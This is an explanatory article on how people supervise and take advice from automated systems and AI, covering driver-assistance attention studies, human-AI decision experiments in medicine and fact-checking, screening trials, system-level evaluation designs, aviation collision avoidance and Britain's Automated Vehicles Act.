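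Emergency braking works so well partly because it reverses the roles. The person drives while the machine monitors for rare events, which machines do without lapses in attention. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* reports that crash reductions grew as Mazda bundled more such features in cars sold between 2015 and 2023.

Studies of attention are less reassuring than the crash data. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study of Volvo's system in which one group of drivers was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat with the system on than when driving unassisted, and some did so more as the month went on. A second study followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot. IIHS reports that many quickly learned how long they could wait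 before the car reminded them to pay attention.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier study in which drivers' chance of appearing disengaged more than doubled after a month with Volvo's system. Like the laboratory work, these studies suggest that people monitor a machine less as they get used to it. But distraction doesn't always lead to a crash, and drivers may choose quiet stretches of road to look at their phones. The studies also used small groups of volunteers, which are not enough to show how much harm the distraction does.

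### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Two crashes in early 2024 show how human supervision of an automated system can fail. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 miles per hour, at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. Three people died, all drivers of other vehicles. In both cases, a driver just ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary car, though the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

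Both Fords had a camera to check that the driver was paying attention. In San Antonio the driver kept looking at the car's central screen, but each brief glance at the road reset the timer for the warning. In Philadelphia the driver was probably looking at a phone held up in front of her, and the system recorded her as facing the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. She had also been drinking and was driving at 72 miles per hour where the limit was 45, so the automation was only one of several causes.

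The NTSB thought the Fords' emergency braking probably couldn't handle a stationary car at night and at that speed. Supervision was therefore most needed in a situation where a driver who had come to trust the car would least expect trouble.

Crash reports can't show which company's system is safest, because companies learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla accounted for 2,439 of the crashes that companies reported to the US government between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. But Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data its cars transmit, whereas Ford found out about the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. By April 2026, the US road safety regulator had stepped up its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving after a series of crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

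Better cameras would help, and giving drivers more to do might too. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes small steering corrections, while Tesla's Autopilot stops keeping the car in its lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that sharing the steering could keep people involved. It relies on a survey of owners, which is weaker evidence than observations of their driving.

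### How much a supervisor helps

Some invented numbers show why it matters how attentive supervisors really are. Suppose a machine makes one error in every 10,000 cases and a person is supposed to catch it. Then:

Errors that get through = machine's errors × (1 − share the supervisor catches)

If a system makes one error per 10,000 cases, a company that assumes its supervisors catch 95% of errors expects 0.05 errors per 10,000 cases to get through. If they catch 30%, roughly the share that people with a steady system caught in the 1993 experiment, 0.7 get through, which is 14 times as many as the company planned for.

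| | Machine's errors per 10,000 cases | Share the supervisor catches | Errors per 10,000 cases that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, as planned | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Good machine, complacent supervisor | 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| Worse machine, alert supervisor | 10 | 95% | 0.5 |
| Good machine, no supervisor | 1 | – | 1 |
| Good machine, complacent supervisor who also causes 0.4 errors | 1 | 30% | 1.1 |

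A machine that makes ten times as many errors as another can still be safer under supervision if its frequent mistakes keep the supervisor alert. This doesn't justify choosing a worse machine, because supervisors' attention may not fall so steeply in practice as errors become rarer. But a company that makes its machine ten times more reliable can't assume that harm will also fall tenfold.

Measuring how many errors a supervisor catches is hard when errors are this rare, since it would take a million cases to get 100 of them. The company could plant fake errors and count how many its supervisors notice. But if it planted them often, supervisors would be more alert than usual, and the test would overstate how many errors they normally catch.

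Even if supervisors do little, removing them once the machine alone is safer than a person doesn't necessarily reduce harm. In the example, a complacent supervisor still prevents 0.3 errors per 10,000 cases, so removing them raises the harm from 0.7 to 1. Removal makes the system safer only if the supervisor causes more errors than they catch, as in the last row of the table. May Mobility's two sleeping drivers show that supervisors cause some errors, but nobody has published figures that establish how often.

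Removing the supervisor may still be the better choice. A full-time employee who prevents 0.3 errors in 10,000 cases is expensive, and the company might prevent more harm by spending the money on better sensors. Engineers who know that nobody will be at the wheel also can't rely on a driver to handle emergencies, as Uber's engineers did. This can work, since Waymo's cars have nobody in the driver's seat and have far fewer crashes than human drivers.

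It works only for a machine that can manage alone. Uber's car couldn't in 2018, and partly automated cars still can't. Bainbridge had a stricter rule for plants that can fail within seconds, before an operator can respond. Such a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and nobody should build it if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Waymo still uses remote workers, but they answer requests from the cars instead of watching for rare faults, so they don't have to stay alert while nothing happens. This arrangement depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and on having enough workers when many cars send requests at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

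## People who take advice from AI

Many people do the work themselves and get suggestions from a machine, as when a radiologist sees a program's estimate next to an X-ray. They are involved in every case, so they have less reason to stop paying attention than people who supervise a machine, but each time they have to decide whether to trust the suggestion.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking the evidence oneself. Examples are a doctor who prescribes what the software suggests without reading the patient's notes and a nurse who skips a check because no alert has appeared. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice.

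### When a pair beats its members

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone.

The researchers measured these gaps with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, so they could pool results from different scales. Pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) and 0.23 below the better member (0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, pairs would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better member.

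Which gap matters depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the alternative is the doctor alone, and the AI helps. If the software could decide by itself, a pair might pass a human benchmark even though the software would make fewer mistakes without the person. The second gap may also be slightly exaggerated. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance decides which scores higher in an experiment, and the researchers compare the pair with whichever was luckier.

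The averages cover very different results. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment in the collection found both patterns with software that was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People working with the software did worse than it did alone on the reviews, but better than either people or the software alone on the birds.

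Scores for each member alone can't predict this. Suppose every case has two possible answers, and the person keeps any answer that the software agrees with. Then:

Pair's accuracy = share both get right + (share they disagree on × how often the person picks the right side)

If the person is right in 81% of cases and the software in 73%, the pair could score anywhere from 54% to 100%, depending on how much their errors overlap and how well the person settles disagreements. The last two rows of the table are estimates that treat both tasks as two-way choices with independent errors.

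| | Fake hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| Software alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Disagreements that the person settled correctly | 60% | 86% |
| The same, if the person had always followed the software | 69% | 39% |

People were good at judging when to trust themselves in the bird task, but in the review task they would have done better by always following the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising bad advice about it.

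The results also depended on the type of task. Pairs lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from fixed options, and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing or making images. The gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

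These experiments used older AI. If the pattern holds, better AI will make human-AI pairs more accurate than people alone, but more of those pairs will do worse than the AI alone.

### Nurses with an early-warning tool

In 1985, David Woods warned that a person paired with an expert program might do worse than the program alone. He has since helped test how nurses respond to AI predictions. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a study of three versions of a tool that helps nurses recognise patients who are close to an emergency. The researchers describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

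The participants, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who had an emergency and low ratings to those who didn't.

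Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% is possible because the score measures how well participants separate emergencies from other cases. Suppose participants without AI rate their concern 3 points higher for emergencies than for other cases. A 60% improvement raises that gap to 4.8 points, a 100% decline removes it, and a 120% decline means they rate their concern 0.6 points higher for the other cases.

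Misleading AI predictions led nurses to misjudge cases they would otherwise have got right. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have been encouraging, because the AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy and could, in principle, have corrected. Adding the highlighted notes to the predictions didn't significantly change the results.

This looks like automation bias, but the researchers think the prediction changed how participants interpreted the patient's data. They don't think participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. If they're right, telling nurses to check the data won't help much, because nurses already check it.

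The experiment can't show how often a real tool misleads nurses. If every prediction were either as good as the best ones or as bad as the worst, AI would lower the average score only when at least three in ten were bad. A hospital could see a good average while nurses miss a few emergencies they would have caught on their own. AI Frontiers recommends testing people with AI that performs well, poorly and in between, and reporting each result separately. Nearly all the participants in the experiment were students, and experienced nurses may be harder to mislead.

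Nurses and AI have also worked well together on real wards. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system that draws on signs of nurses' concern. Patients it monitored were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care than patients with usual care. The additional transfers show that staff acted on the warnings, though they aren't a benefit in themselves.

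Asking users whether AI helps them is a poor substitute for such tests. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own work.

### Radiologists who count evidence twice

The nurses gave bad predictions too much weight, but an AI can mislead radiologists even when they give it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. They read some with no other information, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers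 scored the answers against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers about 18% of the way toward the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had something to add to the AI's estimates, and the researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

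The average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's estimates made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. The estimates also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but made those who had confidently ruled out a condition less accurate.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists changed their minds. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray.

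An invented example shows how these two mistakes interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray, which multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI also reports 31%. If its estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 31%. If it is based on a separate, equally strong sign, the radiologist should multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 9, or 64%.

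| What the AI picked up | Correct estimate | Radiologist who treats it as new evidence at full weight | Radiologist who treats it as new evidence at a quarter of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 31% | 64% | 39% |
| A separate sign | 64% | 64% | 39% |

The radiologist in the last column overestimates the risk in one case and underestimates it in the other. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would fix the second case and make the first much worse. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested two remedies in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. People could learn to reason better about overlapping evidence, or developers could train AI to focus on information people aren't already using. The second remedy might produce an AI that scores lower on its own but helps its users more.

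Until someone corrects these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues think most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of those colleagues, also argued for a clear separation of roles in an editorial he wrote with the physician Eric Topol, described by the radiology society RSNA (2025). The AI in the experiment was several years old, and a more accurate one would probably take over more of the cases.

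### Fact-checkers who trust themselves too much

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a different problem among members of the public. Participants in the United States judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. For some statements, they also saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that statements rated 70% likely to be true were true about 70% of the time.

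| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |

As in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone and slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked best, and once the researchers had done that, showing people the AI's estimate added almost nothing.

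When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. When it put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so they had information it lacked. But they overrated their own knowledge. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points.

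Participants also put in less effort when they saw the AI's estimate. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. This fits automation bias, but the effect on accuracy was small. The same people could check less because they relied on the AI, yet still overrule it too often.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026 that can search the web. They predict that people would still beat it on 13.9% of the statements, but by so little that sending those statements to people would hardly improve on the AI alone. They based this forecast on how people responded to the older model's estimates. If it is right, accuracy is no longer the main reason to keep people in this job.

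### Chatbots and medical questions

Unlike the fact-checkers, who saw a single number, people who ask a chatbot for medical advice have to decide what to tell it and then understand the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios that doctors had written. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

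| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users. It did better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. A chatbot that looked excellent by itself therefore gave people no benefit over their usual methods.

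Information was lost at two points. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their score when tested alone, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then failed to identify the right suggestion. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

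The chatbots made mistakes too. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a type of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. Scores on medical exam questions didn't, and in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on questions about conditions for which its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did poorly on different scenarios.

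The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pairs, because the chatbots working alone received a full description written by doctors, which real patients don't have. The experiment also took place in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Finding out would require testing them with real users, since higher exam scores alone would not show it.

Researchers would have seen the problem if they had applied a human benchmark to people using the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot alone with the control group would have badly misled them. The study is therefore evidence against testing a machine by itself, but it gives little reason to reject human performance as the standard.

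### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that AI advice can improve care comes from a trial that tested the whole process of reading scans. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, the AI's output determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan and helped them detect cancers.

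| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found a significantly larger share of cancers without more false alarms. Earlier results had shown 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

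Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a harder test, because they include those that the readers missed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes a 12% reduction in these cancers with AI. That is the best estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't establish a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. The group with AI had fewer invasive cancers between screenings (75 compared with 89), but the researchers report this difference only descriptively.

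The 29% increase in detection also needs careful interpretation. Based on the group sizes in the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, about 82 women in the group with AI and 93 in the other had a cancer diagnosed between screenings. Combined with the shares in the table, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So AI led to about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Many of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman. Only longer follow-up can show how many of the extra cancers were harmless and how many were worth finding early.

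The trial avoided several problems with the laboratory studies. Radiologists were reading scans of real patients, and the results include any automation bias, neglect of good advice or double counting that occurred. Radiologists also didn't have to give every scan the same attention, since AI determined which scans got a second reader. The trial can't show whether this division of work or the help with detection produced the improvement, or whether AI alone would have done better, but a hospital can choose between the two ways of screening without knowing this.

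The trial tested a mixed system against a human benchmark. It compared the overall results when radiologists worked with AI to those of standard reading by two radiologists. The researchers could make this comparison because they could assign each woman to one process or the other, and could use cancers that appeared later to identify what each process had missed.

### When the software is switched off

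The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists read scans with AI, but radiologists who use it may become worse at reading scans without it. The main evidence for such a loss in medicine is the 2025 colonoscopy study in Poland. After clinics introduced AI, their doctors found growths in about 6 fewer of every 100 patients when working without it.

The study wasn't randomised, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. Three months also seems short for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for years. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp and searched less carefully when it was off. That would harm patients just as much, but a reminder or a few days of practice might fix it. The Norwegian trial found no such drop, but could have missed a modest one.

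Even a real loss of skill wouldn't necessarily make AI harmful overall. Suppose AI raises detection by 6 percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers detection by 6 when it is off. Patients are then better off on average if doctors use AI in more than half of examinations. But if the software adds nothing for experienced doctors, as in Norway, any loss of skill leaves their patients worse off.

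Neither study covers doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it. Bainbridge had a similar worry about plant operators. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this problem, because these doctors never had the skill to lose. Hospitals could check by asking doctors to read old scans without AI every year, including some with cancers that earlier readers had missed. They would then know how well their staff could manage if the software failed.

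## How effects on a whole system can be measured, and who answers for them

The Swedish researchers could measure the effect of AI by assigning each woman to have her scans read with or without it, because how radiologists read one woman's scans has little effect on how they read the next woman's. But people who never ride in a driverless car still have to drive around them, so comparing driverless cars with human-driven ones leaves out how the driverless cars affect everyone else.

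A test of the whole system would include those effects. The strongest practical objection to such a test is that its result comes too late and doesn't show who is responsible. How far this objection holds depends on how researchers collect the evidence.

### Randomising twice

Vaccine researchers have a similar problem. A vaccine also protects people who don't take it, because fewer of their neighbours can infect them, so comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated neighbours understates what the vaccine does. In *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008), the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran set out a design that separates these effects by randomising twice:

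1. Researchers divide people into groups that have little contact with each other, such as towns, and draw lots to decide what share of each group gets the treatment.
2. Within each group, they draw lots again to decide which people get it.

Suppose a company offers driving software for private cars. In half the towns 10% of drivers get it, and in the other half 50% do. The invented results below are crashes per 100 drivers per year.

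| | Drivers with the software | Drivers without it | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-share towns (10%) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| High-share towns (50%) | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

Hudgens and Halloran define four effects, given here as crashes prevented per 100 drivers:

Direct effect = drivers without it, high share − drivers with it, high share = 5.0 − 2.6 = 2.4

Indirect effect = drivers without it, low share − drivers without it, high share = 4.0 − 5.0 = −1.0

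Total effect = drivers without it, low share − drivers with it, high share = 4.0 − 2.6 = 1.4

Overall effect = all drivers, low share − all drivers, high share = 3.8 − 3.8 = 0

The direct effect compares two kinds of driver in the same towns, much as a human benchmark does. The indirect effect is a spillover. The total effect is the sum of the two, and describes what happens to someone who gets the software while it also becomes common. A mixed-system test measures the overall effect. In this deliberately extreme example, drivers with the software have about half as many crashes as their neighbours without it, but making the software five times as common does not reduce crashes across the towns.

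Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), studied a French programme that helped young graduates find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 areas a share of eligible jobseekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then drew lots to decide who got the offer. Those who were offered help were more likely to find steady jobs than those who weren't, but partly because they took jobs the others would have got. The programme had little net benefit, which an ordinary trial would have missed.

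Spillovers can also make a good treatment look weak. Ali and colleagues reported in 2005 on a cholera vaccine in Matlab, Bangladesh, and Hudgens and Halloran use the same trial as an illustration. Where few people had taken the vaccine, unvaccinated people had 7.01 cases per 1,000 and vaccinated people 2.66, so the vaccine seemed to prevent 62% of cases. Where more than half had taken it, the rates were 1.47 and 1.27, and it seemed to prevent only 14%. Both groups were much better off in the second case. (Researchers hadn't randomised the coverage, so other differences between neighbourhoods may explain part of this.)

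The two-stage design assumes that what happens in one group doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful for neighbouring towns because people drive between them. It also needs many groups. A trial with 100,000 drivers in two towns has plenty of data on drivers, but only two towns to compare when measuring the effects of wider use of the software. Comparing 10% adoption with 50% also can't show what happens at 90%.

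Correlated failures are a harder problem. If every car runs the same software, one fault can stop them in all the towns on the same day, so the towns are no longer independent observations. If the fault appears once in five years, a one-year trial will probably miss it.

Driverless taxi companies are unlikely to choose at random how many cars they run in each city. The design is more practical for software that people use at work. A health service could randomly assign hospitals to give diagnostic software to either a quarter or three-quarters of their doctors, then see whether the doctors without it do better or worse when more of their colleagues use it.

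### Launching in one city at a time

Companies already launch in one city after another, which gives researchers a weaker version of the same experiment. They can compare the change in a city where the cars have arrived with the change in a similar city that is still waiting:

Effect = change in the launch city − change in the comparison city

Suppose both cities had 40,000 crashes in the year before the launch. The next year, the launch city has 39,600 and the comparison city has 39,200. Crashes fell by 400 in the launch city and by 800 in the comparison city, so the launch city has 400 more than it would have had if it had matched the comparison city's drop. To separate the spillover from the direct effect, researchers would count only crashes that involve none of the new cars and divide by the miles that people drove.

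This comparison assumes that without the cars, crashes in the two cities would have changed by the same proportion. Companies choose cities for their weather, population growth and friendly officials, and some of these also affect crashes. Researchers can check whether crashes in the two cities rose and fell together in earlier years, or combine several cities into a closer match, but they can't check what would have happened in the launch year without the cars. A regulator could improve the evidence cheaply by approving a list of cities and randomly choosing the order in which they get the cars.

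### Finding 400 crashes among 40,000

In a city with 40,000 crashes a year, a 1% spillover is about 400 crashes, which would be hard to distinguish from chance by comparing two years. If crashes occur independently, each yearly total has a standard deviation of about 200 (the square root of 40,000), and the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 283.

Ordinary yearly swings are larger. Weather, fuel prices, road works and changes in how police record crashes can all shift the total. The table assumes that these swings have a standard deviation of 3% a year in a single city. It also assumes that subtracting a comparison city removes the swings both cities share, leaving chance and a local variation of 1% in each city's yearly change.

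| Comparison | Standard deviation from noise (crashes) | Rise that the study would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One year with the next, chance only | 283 | 790 (2%) |
| One year with the next, with 3% swings | 1,720 | 4,800 (12%) |
| One launch city with one comparison city | 693 | 1,940 (5%) |
| 24 launch cities with 24 comparison cities | 141 | 400 (1%) |

The last column is 2.8 times the one before it, the usual requirement for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Under these assumptions, detecting a 1% spillover takes 48 large cities, and detecting a 0.5% spillover would take about four times as many, more than most countries have.

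If human drivers alone would have 40,000 crashes a year, driverless cars that take over 1% of the miles and crash 80% less often per mile would prevent 320 of them. But if their presence also caused 400 more crashes among human drivers, total crashes would rise, and a study of a single city would not reveal this.

If the cars do 10% of the driving, they prevent 3,200. A spillover large enough to cancel that would show up in a comparison of just two cities. The objection about time is right for a small fleet, but the possible harm is then also small. As the fleet grows, the stakes rise, and so does the chance of finding a harmful spillover before it outweighs the benefit. This is another reason to ask for more evidence before each large increase, though a fleet can do well at every step and still have all its cars stop at once later.

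Researchers would get answers sooner by counting events that happen more often than crashes, such as near misses and hard braking. If a city had 50 near misses for every crash, it would have two million a year, and chance would move that total by less than 0.1%. Researchers would still have to show that fewer of these events mean fewer crashes, because a warning system could make drivers brake hard more often and crash less.

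Britain's Department for Transport received 80 responses when it asked in 2025 how to judge automated vehicles, and respondents disagreed about near misses. Several wanted companies to report all of them as early signs of danger. Some industry respondents said such measures were neither useful nor practical, and another respondent pointed out that human drivers' near misses usually go unrecorded, which leaves nothing to compare with. This lack of data is a serious problem for comparisons with human drivers, but less so for a regulator tracking whether near misses become more common as a fleet grows. The US road safety regulator is looking at the same issue, and the programme in NHTSA's *AV public meeting 2026* (2026) included a panel on early indicators beyond counts of crashes and deaths.

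### Simulating everyone at once

A simulation can estimate how driverless cars will affect traffic before any arrive. Researchers model how each kind of road user behaves, adjust the model until the simulated traffic resembles recordings of real traffic, and run it with different numbers of driverless cars. They can then switch off a third of the traffic signals in the simulation, or cut the cars' connection to the company, and repeat the run thousands of times with small variations.

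Simulation is the only one of the three designs that can study a rare disaster without waiting for one, but its results depend on how the simulated people behave. Recordings from before the launch can't show how drivers will treat the cars after two years of getting used to them. If the modeller assumes people will drive as they do now, the simulation will show no spillover from changed habits. A simulated blackout would also have missed San Francisco's jam unless the modeller had included the remote workers and their queue.

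Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 that a new standard gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual test results are reliable enough to support a safety assessment. Reliability should be easier to show for a simulation of one car's response to a pedestrian than for a simulation of people's habits across a whole city.

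### Collision avoidance in the air

Aviation has had a whole-system test of this kind for decades. Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system (TCAS or ACAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft gets too close, the system instructs the pilot to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units first coordinate which way each aircraft should go.

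To test it, engineers build a large set of simulated encounters based on radar recordings. They run each encounter with the system and again without it, and count how often the aircraft collide or nearly collide, usually meaning that they pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The result is a ratio:

Risk ratio = expected collisions with the system ÷ expected collisions without it

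A ratio of 0.2 means the system removes 80% of the risk. The ratio includes collisions the system causes as well as those it fails to prevent, since an order to climb can send an aircraft into one that would have passed safely above. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation standards, sets different limits on the ratio depending on the other aircraft.

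| The other aircraft | Highest risk ratio allowed |
|---|---|
| Doesn't have the system | 0.18 |
| Has the system, and its pilot obeys | 0.04 |
| Has the system, but its pilot doesn't respond | 0.32 |

The last row shows that an equipped aircraft whose pilot ignores the system can be more dangerous than one without it, mainly because the units on the two aircraft have coordinated their instructions and only one pilot is following them. Testing one unit by itself couldn't reveal this danger.

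The limits assume that the pilot whose system is under test obeys it promptly. If that pilot ignores one instruction in five, and ignoring it leaves the risk as it would be without the system, the ratio against unequipped aircraft nearly doubles, from 0.18 to about 0.34 (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 1), without any change to the software.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were on a collision course at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had an automatic collision-avoidance system. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the system instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided. All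 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Each unit's advice was correct and would have worked if both crews had followed it. In their 2004 report, the German accident investigators also blamed the way aviation had introduced the system. Rules from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a pilot should do when the controller and the system disagreed. The danger was known before the accident, because two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way in January 2001. In 2003 ICAO clarified that pilots must follow the system even if a controller says otherwise. A later version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when the other aircraft goes the wrong way.

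The risk ratio is a good precedent because it measures a mixed system, gives a result before a new version enters service, and includes disobedient pilots as a normal part of the test. But aircraft are an easy case, because an encounter usually involves two of them, lasts about a minute, and leaves trained pilots only a few possible responses. A busy junction has dozens of people who haven't been trained to respond to a driverless car. And at Überlingen, even a good model of two aircraft wasn't enough, because it left out the controller.

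### An Act with both tests

A third view is that a machine should have to pass both tests, and Britain has put a version of this into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must write a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain will be better with these vehicles than it would otherwise be.

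The first aim is a human benchmark and the second concerns the whole system. Vehicles can achieve either aim without achieving the other, so requiring both is stricter than requiring one. The Act requires the statement to be written to achieve both aims, rather than making them two separate tests for each vehicle.

People disagreed about which human driver should set the standard for the first aim. According to the Department for Transport, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who doesn't cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but not on how much safer, so the commissions left the decision to the minister. In a later consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

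The department published a draft of the statement in June 2026. The draft proposes to judge the first aim mainly before a vehicle goes on the road, by checking its behaviour against ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and behaving predictably. A company that compares its vehicle with people should use data from similar places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, but such data will be hard to find.

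Some of the principles concern other people on the road, but they apply to one vehicle at a time. For example, vehicles should interact safely with emergency services, which includes detecting and following their instructions. A Waymo that obeys a firefighter's hand signals would do well on this principle, but a test of that car wouldn't show what happens when hundreds of others need help at once. Another principle is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, which no test of a single vehicle can establish.

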